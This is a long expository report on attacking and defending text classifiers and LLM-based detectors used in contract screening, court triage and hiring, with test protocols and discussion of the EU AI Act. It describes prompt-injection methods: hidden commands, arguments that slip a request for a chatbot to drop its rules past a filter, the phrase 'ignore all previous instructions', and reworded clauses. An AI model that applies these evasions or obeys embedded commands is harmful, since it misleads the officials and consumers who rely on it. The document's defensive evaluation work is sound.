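The researchers also tried two general-purpose language models from Anthropic as detectors, with instructions to check whom a passage addresses and what effect it seeks. The gap between harmful and harmless directions rose to 94 points for the cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and 98 for the stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8. Haiku still flagged the harmless request for the effective date about 80 per cent of the time. In a staged version, Haiku read every passage and Opus reread only those Haiku flagged. This version caught 90 per cent of the unauthorised directions, flagged neither the clean contracts nor the harmless request, and cost less than a sixth as much as using Opus throughout.

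The false-positive rate of zero may come from a small sample. Haiku's published false-positive rates, 1.67 and 5 per cent, correspond exactly to one and three contracts in 60, but not to any whole number of contracts out of 683 or 510. If the language models screened only 60 clean contracts from each collection, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5 per cent. The second stage can also discard correct flags, because the staged detector drops every flag that Opus rejects, and Opus recognised fewer of the scope claims than Haiku did.

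It is unclear how well the ranking would hold elsewhere. When the researchers changed the question from service levels to confidentiality, ProtectAI v2 ranked attacked contracts above their originals 77 per cent of the time, up from 37 per cent. An authority would have to test filters on its own questions. It would also have to test attacks on the staged detector itself, because both of the detector's models read text that the attacker wrote.

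### Keeping instructions apart from the document

Separation aims to make a command powerless even if it goes unrecognised, whereas a filter must recognise a command to stop it. Barach's system puts the employer's instructions first, including a rule that the candidate's text is data and that the model must never follow instructions inside it. The résumé comes next, between two markers. The software removes any copies of the markers from the résumé, because an applicant could otherwise type the closing marker and follow it with orders that seemed to come from the employer.

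Barach tested the fence along with three filtering steps, which remove hidden text, normalise characters and delete phrases that look like instructions. He used 104 synthetic résumés, 72 of which contained an attack. He counted an attack as successful only if the model followed its instructions or rated the résumé higher than the same résumé without the attack.

| Defence | Successful attacks (%) |
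|---|---|
| None | 100.0 |
| Deleting suspicious phrases | 61.1 |
| Removing hidden text | 33.3 |
| All three filtering steps | 16.7 |
| Fence alone | 0.0 |
| Filtering and fence | 0.0 |

The zero follows from the test's design. Barach used a short program he had written instead of a language model. The program obeys commands outside the fence and ignores those inside it, so the fence could not fail. He acknowledges that real models respect such a fence only partly. *JevAdvBench* supports his caution. Commands in the document changed most of Jev's correct answers, even though Jev takes the document and the developer's question in separate fields. Developers can train a model to respect the boundary, but an office that rents a model over the internet usually can't.

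In tests of filtering, a separate detector caught 68 of the 72 attacks and raised no false alarms on the 32 clean résumés. All four misses were paraphrased commands in visible text. Barach concludes that attackers face a dilemma, because hiding text is itself a sign of an attack, while anyone who reads the page can spot a visible command. The point about visible commands is weaker for contracts. Heimann and colleagues point out that a command written as a drafting note looks just like something an editor forgot to delete, so a drafter who is caught can plausibly deny any intent.

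### Training on attacked texts

For their adversarial training, Raj and Devi chose the classifier's internal numbers $\theta$ to minimise, in simplified form,

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\gamma\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)$$

where $x$ is a court case, $y$ its label, $x'$ a version with synonyms chosen to fool the classifier, and $\gamma$ the weight given to the altered version. They trained on ordinary cases for three passes through the data, then on ordinary and altered cases for seven more. They compared this with a cheaper form of data augmentation, which translates each case into French and back to get a slightly different wording. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of H-BERT, the classifier that reads whole cases.

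| Task | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, back-translation | Attacked, adversarial training | Unattacked, ordinary → adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights violation | 39.2 | 46.1 | 69.3 | 81.0 → 83.7 |
| US subject area | 43.2 | 45.0 | 61.5 | 78.0 → 78.1 |
| Indian petition | 37.2 | 42.0 | 58.3 | 74.9 → 71.5 |

Adversarial training recovered between half and three-quarters of the accuracy that the attack had removed, with little or no loss of accuracy on ordinary cases. Back-translation helped much less, probably because it produces random changes, whereas the attack searches for harmful ones. Even with adversarial training, accuracy on the Indian task, which has two possible answers, was only eight points above guessing.

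The training and the test used the same kind of synonym attack, so the gains are little evidence of robustness to other kinds. Raj and Devi do not make clear whether they searched for new attacks on the retrained classifier or reused altered cases that had fooled the old one. Reusing those cases would make the defence look stronger. Because their similarity check was lenient, the training may also have taught the classifier to ignore differences that matter in law.

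Newer work confirms that adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of attack used in training. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that training on swapped words and characters steadily improved resistance to such swaps but did not reliably help against inserted passages. Training on inserted passages helped most against insertions and less against swaps. Training on paraphrases gave weak and inconsistent gains. A developer who wants protection against several kinds of attack therefore has to train on several kinds.

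Some developers save time by slightly shifting the list of numbers that represents a text instead of rewriting the text. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) calls this a very crude stand-in for real rewording, because texts with similar numbers can differ in meaning. Its alternative is to have a language model paraphrase the malicious text.

Chai and colleagues combine adversarial training with paraphrasing. When a new text arrives, a language model writes several paraphrases of it, a group of classifiers scores the original and the paraphrases, and the system takes a weighted average. Suppose a reworded void clause scores 0.3, but four paraphrases score 0.8, 0.75, 0.8 and 0.7. The plain average is 0.67, so the system flags the clause. Chai and colleagues report better accuracy under attack on hate speech, rumours and extremist content. On contracts,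 the paraphrasing model would have to keep every word like "shall" or "six", and a tester would need to check that it does. Paraphrasing would also preserve any flawed argument in the text.

### How a certificate works

Certified robustness rests on a proof, as with the image classifier that Tramèr and colleagues attacked. For text, one route to such a proof is randomised smoothing. As *CluCERT* (2025) explains it, the program makes many random copies of a text, masking some words and replacing them with similar ones. It classifies every copy and returns the most common label:

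$$g(w)=\arg\max_{c}\;\mathbb{P}\big[f(T(w))=c\big]$$

Here $w$ is the text, $T(w)$ a random copy, $f$ the ordinary classifier and $c$ a label.

The proof is easiest to follow if the program only masks words. Suppose a clause has $n$ words and each copy shows $k$ of them, chosen at random. An attacker replaces $d$ words. The chance that a copy shows at least one replaced word is

$$\Delta=1-\binom{n-d}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

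The attack leaves all the other copies unchanged, so it can change the share of copies labelled "void" by at most $\Delta$. If that share is $p$ before the attack and there are two labels, "void" is certain to remain the majority label whenever $p-\Delta>0.5$.

If a clause has 20 words and each copy shows five of them, $\Delta$ is 0.25 for one replaced word, so the certificate requires more than 75 per cent of copies to be labelled "void". For two replaced words, $\Delta$ is 0.45 and the requirement rises to about 95 per cent. If 90 per cent of copies are labelled "void", the certificate covers any change of one word but not two. The program has to estimate $p$ from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds only at a stated level of confidence, and each clause may need hundreds or thousands of classifications.

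A certificate for any one-word change also covers replacing "six" with "five" in the late-payment clause, so the program would still label the lawful version void. No classifier can label both versions correctly and have a certificate covering every one-word change to either. The certificate does not cover reordered or completely rewritten sentences.

Other methods cover different kinds of edits. *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes words at an adjustable rate instead of masking them. Deletion can make a longer and a shorter text identical, so deletion methods can also cover a limited number of added or removed words. A certificate can also be restricted to a list of approved synonyms. This comes closer to legal equivalence, but somebody has to write the list, and Baral's experiments suggest that software would barely distinguish "must" from "may". If lawyers approved a list for a particular type of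 clause, the guarantee would be legally sound for those substitutions, but a trader could still use others that it doesn't cover.

### Defences that face an attacker who adapts

Defences that stop nearly every attack on a fixed list have often failed against attackers who adapt to them, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) and *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) both report. A fixed list can't measure how well a defence withstands such attackers, because its compilers chose the attacks without seeing how the defence responds. For example, a drafter who learns that a filter looks for "ignore all previous instructions" will write something else.

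This lowers the value of several results above. Murray, Heimann and colleagues, and Thienpreecha and Subramanian all used attacks that did not respond to the detector, so their detection rates describe attackers who don't know about the defence. Those rates may apply to a job applicant who copies a trick from the internet, but they are a poor guide to a company with lawyers and a contract it means to use for years. Barach ran a better test by writing paraphrases to get around his own filter, but he wrote them only once and did not revise them after seeing which ones failed.

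### Defences against flawed arguments

*JevAdvBench* tested no defence against flawed arguments, and notes that defences which look for instructions are not designed to catch them. Later work has produced one candidate defence. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) studies cases in which outsiders can add comments to a record, such as replies to a support ticket. The attacker's comments may reinterpret the facts, add a step of reasoning, propose another reading of the test or praise a wrong option, but they may not add a fact, give a command or claim authority. A second language model, which doesn't know the correct answer, rejects comments that break these rules. Comments that passed this check reversed about a third of Jev's correct decisions and between 47 and 67 per cent of those made by five other models.

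Their defence, the Provenance Gate, asks the model to decide with the outsiders' comments and again without them. If the answers differ, the gate keeps the second answer and holds back the change. The decision it returns is always

$$M(s_0\oplus A,\;q)$$

where $M$ is the model, $s_0$ the original record, $A$ any additions from authorised people and $q$ the question. The outsiders' comments don't appear in the formula, so no comment can alter the result, however long an attacker searches. The gate blocked every attack that the researchers replayed, needed at most one extra query per decision and still accepted new facts from authorised sources.

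The gate does protect decisions, but its effect is the same as deciding without the comments. An agency could use it for a complaint with third-party remarks attached, provided the agency trusts the complaint itself. It would not help with a contract or court filing, where the person with a motive to mislead wrote the main record. Treating that record as authorised would leave the flawed argument in, while treating it as unauthorised would leave nothing to decide on.

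The underlying definition fits courts badly too. Wang and colleagues count any change in the model's answer as manipulation unless an authorised change of facts caused it. But a good legal argument often adds no facts. A judge may rightly decide differently after a lawyer points out that another clause already in the contract defines "defective". When the model's first answer is wrong, the gate will hold back a comment that would have corrected it.

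A court might get part of the benefit in triage by asking for key facts, such as the hearing date, in separate fields and classifying only those. A paragraph about why lost time can never be recovered would then not affect the priority. This arrangement is untested, and it would not protect against false dates.

### The defences compared

Only changes to the model address a void clause that a trader has reworded, because it hides nothing and commands nothing.

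| Defence | Main result | Weakness of the evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing file and page | Murray: all 113 hidden commands found; 3 false alarms in 3,257 papers | He searched for documents using phrases on the tool's own list | Hidden text with innocent wording; all visible text |
| Small injection filters | Heimann and colleagues: at most 38% recall at 1% false positives | Fixed set of commands | Scope claims; arguments; reworded clauses |
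| Two-stage detector | Heimann and colleagues: 90% recall, no false positives | Probably few clean contracts; no adaptive attacker | Some scope claims; arguments; reworded clauses; attacks on the detector |
| Fence around the document | Barach: none of 72 attacks succeeded | Simulated model that could not disobey the fence | Commands that real models follow anyway; false claims; arguments |
| Adversarial training | Raj and Devi: accuracy under attack up from 39% to 69% on human rights cases | Same kind of attack in training and test | Inserted passages; unfamiliar kinds of rewording |
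| Certified robustness | Proof for a stated set of word changes | The set may include edits that change the law | Every edit outside the set |
| Provenance Gate | Wang and colleagues: every replayed attack blocked | Requires a record that the office can trust | Arguments in the main document |

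## How to test a classifier before and after it is put to use

A consumer authority considering an unfair-clause detector needs to know how many unfair clauses the detector misses in ordinary contracts and how easily a trader could make it miss more. The following protocol measures both.

1. Write down the threat model.
2. Collect contracts, have legal experts label the clauses, and split the collection by document and by drafter.
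3. Measure ordinary accuracy and how often the answer changes when the same text is sent again.
4. Build some edits that keep the correct label and others that change it.
5. Search for attacks within a stated budget.
6. Have legal experts check the successful attacks without seeing the detector's answers.
7. Test the whole process, from the uploaded file to the official's decision.
8. Compare the results with pass marks set before anyone saw them.

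A court could test a triage program in the same way, using filings instead of contracts and priority levels instead of "fair" and "unfair".

### The threat model and the documents

The threat model in *JevAdvBench* is a useful template. It covers attackers who want a wrong decision and attackers who want to overload staff with referrals. It also distinguishes people who write only part of the text from people who can change the question or the answer options.

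For the detector, the authority might describe the attacker as a trader or its law firm, who wants an unfair clause to pass unflagged and can reword it in any way that keeps the trader's advantage. It might add that the attacker can't query the detector but has the public training data, a similar public model and five working days. The public model belongs in the description because attacks that work on one model often work on another. Even if the detector is private, traders get some slow feedback, because they learn from the authority's letters which clauses it objected to.

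Xu and colleagues kept all the clauses of each contract together, in either the training data or the test data. That isn't enough if one law firm or template seller supplies many shops, because the detector may have trained on the same paragraph under another shop's name. The authority should keep all of a drafter's contracts together, and search for shared passages when it doesn't know who drafted a contract. It should also withhold the test contracts from the company that supplies the detector.

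### Accuracy and noise

The authority should next measure precision and recall on complete contracts, where unfair clauses are as rare as they are in practice. It should then submit the same clauses again, first with an identical request and then with harmless changes to the request. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) reports such a test on 510 judgements about contracts. Jev changed 0.8 per cent of its answers when the request was identical and 1.6 per cent when the statements it had to judge were reordered. The small model Qwen-3.5-4B changed none of its answers to identical requests but 16.3 per cent after reordering, so repeating identical requests alone would have made it look more stable than Jev. Some of the changed answers may have been corrections, so these figures measure instability, not error.

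### Edits with known effects

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a method in which testers list the abilities a task requires and write simple tests for each. CheckList is adapted from software engineering, where testers often check a program's behaviour without looking at its code. The table applies CheckList's three types of test to the detector.

| Type of test | Example | Expected result |
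|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "The seller is never liable for injuries it causes." | Unfair |
| Invariance | Change the shop's name | Same label |
| Directional expectation | Cut the notice period for price rises from 30 days to none | The "unfair" score does not fall |

Invariance and directional tests don't need a labelled collection, because the tester only compares the classifier's answers before and after a text is edited. A lawyer still has to confirm that the expected result is right.

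Ribeiro and colleagues used their testing method, CheckList, to find basic errors in models that scored well on ordinary tests. Commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon misjudged at least 90 per cent of sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". A BERT model was 91 per cent accurate at spotting duplicate questions, but when one question in a test pair used "before" and the other used "after", it treated them as duplicates 98 per cent of the time. A contract detector with that fault could not tell notice before a price rise from notice after it. In a user study, people with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it.

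Those models are obsolete, but newer work has extended the method. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak et al., 2025) applies software testing to language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. *JevBench* (2026) checks decision models against 50 rules of probability and choice, such as the rule that the probabilities of separate outcomes must add up correctly. Passing such tests does not show that a model is robust to attack. Open-Jev-9B was the most consistent model on *JevBench*, yet the attacks in *JevAdvBench* reversed 45.5 per cent of its correct decisions.

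Lawyers have to decide which edits change the label. Roy Choudhury and colleagues give their annotators two examples from employment contracts. In the first, an employer replaces a duty to pay overtime at 1.5 times the regular rate with a statement that employees "may" receive what management decides, which breaks US labour law. In the second, a promise to comply with employment law becomes a promise of "reasonable efforts", which weakens the commitment but is not a clear breach. If an authority counted the second edit as label-changing, it would score a correct answer from the detector as an error.

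Each edit that changes the correct label should also be paired with a harmless edit of similar size. Otherwise, a detector that reacts to every edit would appear to distinguish legally significant edits from harmless ones. Baral lists the lack of this control as a limitation of his own test.

### A search with a stated budget

Attack results mean little unless the tester also reports how many queries the attack needed. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2024), in *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment*, point out that the usual measures ignore this number, which can determine whether an attack is practical. In one of their examples, a classifier had labelled a sentence as propaganda with 95 per cent certainty. A program tried 26 versions of the sentence and reversed the label by replacing "Despite" with "Given" at the start.

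The authority should set the budget in queries and in working hours. Even 1,000 queries per clause can quickly add up to a large total. The searches in *JevAdvBench* used just over a million queries, and 62 per cent of them tested character changes, which were far less successful than flawed arguments. An office with less money could spend it on edits a drafter might plausibly make, such as splitting a clause in two, moving an exception into the definitions or adding reassuring phrases.

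Some of the attackers should be people. The models tested on AdvGLUE, a public collection of adversarial examples from 2021, did worst on the human-written examples. For contracts, a lawyer who normally drafts for traders would be a good choice. If the threat model says that traders can't query the detector, the testers should use a public substitute to search for wordings that fool it, and send only their final wordings to the real detector. They should also run a search directly on the real detector to measure how much protection the secrecy gives.

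### Checking that the attacks are real

Many edits that flip a label also change the meaning of the text. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two programs that replace words with synonyms. People rated whether the edits preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average ratings for the two programs were 3.28 and 2.70, both below the 4 that the researchers required. One edit changed the description of a film from "riveting" to "baffling". Across both programs, 38 per cent of the edits introduced grammatical errors. When the researchers tightened one program's rules to match human judgements, its success rate fell from over 80 per cent to under 20.

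They also criticised earlier studies for asking people whether two texts were "similar", because people may call texts similar when only a few words differ. Tests on contracts should instead ask whether the clause still has the same legal effect.

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) describe building AdvGLUE with 14 attack methods and discarding about 90 per cent of the examples generated. Automatic filters removed 60 to 80 per cent of the examples, because they did not fool other models or had changed too many words. Of the rest, annotators could not agree on 30 to 40 per cent and gave another 20 to 30 per cent a new label. The abstract attributes the 90 per cent figure to changed meanings and confused annotators, but a smaller, though still large, share of the examples that people checked was unusable, roughly 50 to 70 per cent.

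Some attacks are much better at preserving a text's correct label. In *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021), people who were not shown the labels correctly classified 94 per cent of altered film reviews and 91 per cent of altered sentence pairs. Because attacks differ this much, an authority has to check its own attacks and can't just reduce a reported success rate by a standard amount.

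Software is a poor substitute for expert reviewers here. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested automated judges on 6,442 human-verified samples from attacks on language models. The judges' accuracy fell almost to chance under attack, and they greatly overestimated how often the attacks had succeeded. The study covered harmful output rather than contract clauses, but its result is consistent with the weak agreement between machine reviewers in *JevAdvBench*.

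The experts should receive a shuffled mix of original clauses, successful attacks, failed attacks and label-changing edits, without being told which is which. They should label each clause before comparing it with the original to judge whether the legal effect is the same. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) recommends comparing people's accuracy on altered and original texts, since a clear drop on the altered texts means that many of the attacks are invalid. The labels for the original clauses also show how often lawyers disagree about unaltered text.

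A few planted errors can show whether reviewers catch mistakes. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026) planted 16 errors in questions about Bangladeshi law to test its two judges. One judge caught all 16 and the other caught three. The first judge also wrongly flagged one of six legally harmless edits, but with so small a sample, its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 56 per cent.

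### Testing the whole process

A detector that passes every test on clean text may still fail in use, because other software extracts the text it classifies. The authority should put the test clauses into PDFs, scanned pages and web pages, and check that the extracted text matches what a customer sees. Some of these files should contain concealed text, look-alike letters, or clauses that appear only after a click.

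A classifier also needs to be tested within the complete system that uses it, to see whether its weaknesses persist there. *JevAdvBench* includes a trial on Agentgateway, open-source software that can use Jev to screen messages before they reach a chatbot. Jev scored a request for the chatbot to drop its rules at 2.5 on a danger scale from 0 to 3, and Agentgateway blocked it. The researchers then inserted an argument that the request only concerned the format of the answer. The average score fell to 1.8, below the threshold of 2, and the message got through in all three attempts. The researchers had found this argument while attacking a different question, and chose it from several they tried on a copy of the filter. The trial therefore shows that such an attack can work on a complete system, but not how often it does.

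For contract screening, the test should include the authority's lawyers. The authority could give one group of lawyers contracts with the detector's flags and another group the same contracts without them. The contracts would include unfair clauses that the detector misses and fair clauses that it flags. If the lawyers with the flags find fewer of the unfair clauses that the detector misses, the flags are drawing their attention away from unflagged text. The lawyers should have their normal workload and time limits, because a careful review of five contracts is weak evidence of how they would review the hundredth contract of the week.

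### Pass marks fixed in advance

An authority should write down the data, the attack methods, the budget, the measures and the pass marks before testing begins. If it chooses the marks after seeing the results, it can choose ones that the detector has already met. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* recorded a hash of its test plan, which is a string of characters calculated from the file. Any later edit to the plan would produce a different hash, which lets others check that the plan has not changed. An authority could publish the hash before the test and the plan afterwards, which would keep the attacks secret from the supplier until then.

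*TenetBench* (2026) gives an example of a pass mark set in advance. It tests whether a model that judges breaches of professional codes uses the clause it receives. The researchers replaced the relevant clause with one that should not apply, and required at least 80 per cent of the verdicts to be "not violated". A model that still found a violation might have been reacting to the style of the answer. An authority could test a prompted detector in the same way by replacing the legal rule in the prompt with an irrelevant one.

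The plan should state whether the pass mark applies to the observed rate or to the upper end of its 95 per cent confidence interval. Suppose the authority allows attacks to succeed on at most 20 per cent of clauses. If 18 of 100 attacks succeed, the detector passes on the observed rate but fails on the upper end of the interval, which is 27 per cent. The authority also has to decide what happens after a failure. If the supplier may fix the detector and try again, the next test needs new clauses and new attacks, because the supplier could train the detector on the old ones.

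### What to report

Suppose a test set contains 125 unfair clauses, and the detector catches 100 of them before any attack. The testers then use three methods on those 100 clauses. The table gives invented results.

| Measure | What the testers count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success per method | Caught clauses that each method turns into misses | Synonyms 10%; rewritten sentences 20%; reassuring additions 30% |
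| Success by any method | Caught clauses that at least one method turns into misses | 45% |
| Missed harmful cases | Unfair clauses missed with or without an attack | 25 + 45 = 70 of 125 |
| Wrong automatic actions | Wrong decisions that take effect without review | 18 contracts with unfair clauses closed unread |
| Added review load | Extra cases that the attack sends to staff | 60 false flags, or ten hours at ten minutes each |
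| Results by group | Success by any method within each group | Liability clauses 15 of 60 (25%); arbitration clauses 30 of 40 (75%) |

The three methods have an average success rate of 20 per cent, but a trader who tried all three could get more than twice that share of clauses through. The average also doesn't show that three-quarters of the arbitration clauses are vulnerable. The authority should report how many customers the 70 missed clauses affect as well, because none of the percentages measures this.

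Real results vary at least as much. Lan and colleagues report that, after the label check, attacks on Jev succeeded on 36.6 per cent of items overall. But in one format the rate was 3.3 per cent for choosing a software function and 77.3 per cent for spotting injected instructions. An office that used Jev to spot injected instructions would badly underestimate the risk if it relied on the overall figure.

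The groups should reflect who could be harmed. For a contract detector, they might be based on clause type, language, industry and trader size. For claims or complaints, the testers should compare honest people writing in their first language with those writing in a second, because a defence may reject more text from the second group. Results for small groups have wide margins of error. If no attack succeeds on ten clauses in a rare category, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent.

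Testers can also measure success per clause or per wording. If they try ten wordings of each of 100 clauses and exactly one wording of each clause works, the attack has succeeded on every clause but with only 10 per cent of the wordings. Lan and colleagues report both rates. The per-clause rate describes a trader who can keep trying, and the per-wording rate describes one who picks a single wording without knowing which will work. The share of clauses on which at least one method succeeds also rises as testers add methods, so a comparison between two detectors is fair only if both faced the same methods and budget.

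### What 300 successful tests prove

Suppose that 300 independent tests produce no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

If a classifier passes all 300 tests, its failure rate is probably below about 1 per cent. When there are no failures, this upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 tests without a failure. One failure in 300 tests would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

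Testers need unfair clauses to measure how often the detector misses them. If one clause in ten is unfair, as in the CLAUDETTE contracts, the experts have to label about 3,000 clauses to find 300 unfair ones. Existing detectors would miss some of these. Braun and Matthes's classifier missed four of 45 void clauses, and at that rate it would miss about 27 of 300. A perfect score is more realistic on a narrower test, such as whether the extraction software delivers all the visible text.

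The 300 tests must also be independent. If they come from 15 contracts with 20 unfair clauses each, clauses by the same drafter will tend to pass or fail together. If they always do, the authority has only 15 independent results and the upper bound is 18 per cent. *JevAdvBench* allows for this by calculating its margins of error from whole scenarios rather than single questions.

Above all, the bound applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the sample, and a trader doesn't choose a clause at random. Suppose 1 per cent of the possible rewordings of a clause would pass the detector. A trader who tries 300 of them at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that passes, since $1-0.99^{300}\approx 0.95$. A trader who learns from each result needs fewer attempts. A 1 per cent failure rate can therefore be reassuring for ordinary contracts and still give almost no protection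 against a determined drafter.

### How long it takes to find a failure

The effort needed to find a failure is a useful second measure. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used it in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* because their classifiers failed too rarely for ordinary tests to tell them apart. The classifiers blocked story continuations in which a character gets hurt. On 2,447 such passages, each of four versions missed two or three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

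The researchers therefore paid people to write harmful passages that the classifier would miss, and divided the total working time by the number of successes. Against the first version, a success took 20 minutes on average, or 13 minutes with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. After the researchers trained the classifier on earlier attacks, the averages rose to 44 and 26 minutes. The training roughly doubled the time needed for a successful attack, which the ordinary test could not have shown.

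These times depend on who is searching and on the threshold they have to beat. The hired writers tended to submit borderline cases, while the researchers found more blatant failures with the same tool, partly because they used different strategies. The writers succeeded once the classifier's score fell below 0.05, but in the ordinary test the filter blocked anything above about 0.002. Beating that stricter filter would probably have taken longer, so an authority should measure effort at the threshold it intends to use.

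Testers who find nothing can still report a lower bound on the time needed. Sixty hours without a success suggest that testers of similar skill would need at least 20 hours on average, provided their chance of success stays constant from hour to hour. Whether 20 hours is enough to deter a business depends on what the label is worth to it. A small shop might give up, but a platform with 100,000 customers could easily pay a lawyer for that time.

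Query counts from successful searches alone can mislead. In *JevAdvBench*, successful paraphrases took fewer queries than successful flawed arguments, which makes paraphrasing look more efficient, but it worked on far fewer questions. Testers should report the share of all tested clauses on which the attack succeeded within 10, 100 and 1,000 queries.

### Monitoring a detector in use

Test results apply only to the version tested. *JevAdvBench* specified version 1.13.0 of Jev in every request and confirmed that every response came from it. An authority that rents a model should require the same, because a supplier could otherwise replace the model without warning. The authority should repeat the tests after any change to the model, prompt, threshold or extraction software. It should also retest after a new attack is published and after a new court ruling, which can change the correct labels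 even if the software stays the same.

Between tests, lawyers should regularly read a random sample of the clauses that the detector did not flag. Suppose they read 300 of 10,000 unflagged clauses and find three that are unfair. The best estimate is that the detector missed 100, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 20 to 290. If the sample also contains some flagged clauses and the lawyers don't know which are which, the detector's output can't influence them.

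The authority can compare results from one quarter to the next. A rising share of misses may mean that traders have adapted, although new kinds of contract could have the same effect. The authority can also check contracts that cover many customers, or clauses that a trader reworded after a warning. These targeted checks are more likely to find evasion, but the authority must keep their results separate from the random sample, because including them would overstate the overall miss rate.

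When someone finds a clause that the detector missed, the incident record should contain the original file, the extracted text, the model version, the prompt, the score, the threshold and what the staff did. With these, the authority can rerun the case and work out whether the extraction, the model or the review failed. It should then search its other contracts for the same wording, since the trader or its law firm may have used it elsewhere. The authority can add the clause to the set it reruns after every update, but the clause should not count towards the next pass mark, because the supplier may have trained the detector to catch that exact sentence.

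## What regulators and courts require as evidence

The European Union's AI Act requires some AI systems to withstand adversarial examples, but a program that checks contract terms for consumers is probably not one of them. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has acted against two companies that made advertising claims their evidence didn't support. Neither the AI Act nor the FTC's rules set a maximum attack success rate, so an office that relies on a text classifier has to decide how much evidence is enough.

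### The duty to withstand attacks

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The main technical rule, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires these systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their lifetime.

Article 15 treats mistakes and attacks separately. Paragraph 4 requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise from its interaction with people. Paragraph 5 requires it to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities, with measures that address, where appropriate, "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The Act therefore treats what researchers call adversarial robustness mostly as a matter of cybersecurity.

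The word "unauthorised" fits some of these attacks better than others. A litigant may file a document but isn't permitted to hide instructions to the court's software in it in white type. A claimant who rewords a true story until it scores well, or who openly makes bad arguments, is using the document for its ordinary purpose. A court could read the paragraph broadly, to cover anyone who manipulates a result without permission, or narrowly, to cover something closer to hacking. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions, which they think scholars have neglected, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

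The supplier must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Article 13 of the Act requires the instructions to also include the levels of robustness and cybersecurity for which the supplier tested the system. Neither article specifies a test or a pass mark, though the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks. Fraunhofer FOKUS's compliance checklist, *Article 15*, has yes-or-no items for documented error rates and for reports of robustness tests under difficult conditions. A supplier could truthfully tick the robustness item after testing only with synonyms, which seldom changed Jev's answers, even if flawed arguments changed three-quarters of them.

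### Which classifiers are high-risk

*Annex III*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the high-risk uses in eight areas. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the list. The table combines the two.

| Use | Point in Annex III | Likely class |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a judgment from the parties' filings | 8(a) | High-risk |
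| Summarising a case and picking out its legal issues for a judge | 8(a) | Probably high-risk |
| Sorting new claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | 8(a) | Can be exempt |
| Interpreting facts or law for an arbitrator | 8(a) | High-risk |
| Deciding who is entitled to essential public benefits | 5(a) | High-risk |
| Assessing a person's creditworthiness | 5(b) | High-risk, except tools that detect financial fraud |
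| Assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance | 5(c) | High-risk |
| Filtering job applications | 4(a) | High-risk |
| Checking contract terms for consumers | None | Not high-risk |

A system's intended purpose determines its risk class. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change the class, because high-risk systems must have human oversight anyway. A supplier can claim an exemption if, for example, the system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people. A résumé screener that predicts how well applicants will work is profiling them, so it can't be exempt.

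The exemption for sorting claims leaves a gap in the rules for courts. Under the draft, the supplier loses the exemption if the program also recommends whether a claim is admissible, even when court staff check the recommendation. Ranking applications by urgency falls between sorting claims and recommending whether to admit them. If a court treats ranking as preparatory work, Article 15 won't apply to it, although a wrong ranking can delay an applicant by weeks and the concealed command in the São Paulo petition was written for triage. The supplier of an exempt system must still document why it considers the system exempt and register it in an EU database.

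Point 8(a) does not cover tools for the parties and their lawyers, such as the program an employer's lawyer might use to draft a defence. The Parauapebas command seems to have been aimed at that kind of program. In *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026), a London litigation lawyer argues that the opposing solicitor is more likely than a judge to run a filing through AI software.

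Article 15 also appears not to apply to programs that assess insurance claims, such as one that wrongly labels a home burglary claim as fraudulent. Point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance and doesn't mention paying claims.

A private tool that rates a shop's terms for consumers falls outside the high-risk list because its user is not a judicial authority and it evaluates a contract rather than a person. The same reasoning probably covers a public consumer authority. The draft excludes competition authorities acting as administrative bodies from the term "judicial authority", and UOKiK, which enforces both competition and consumer law, is such a body when it screens templates. But the classification depends on how the tool is used. If a supplier sold the same detector to a consumer complaints board to help interpret disputed terms, it would be high-risk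 wherever the board's decisions bind at least one side. Traders could fool the detector with the same wording in all three settings, but only the complaints board could demand compliance with Article 15.

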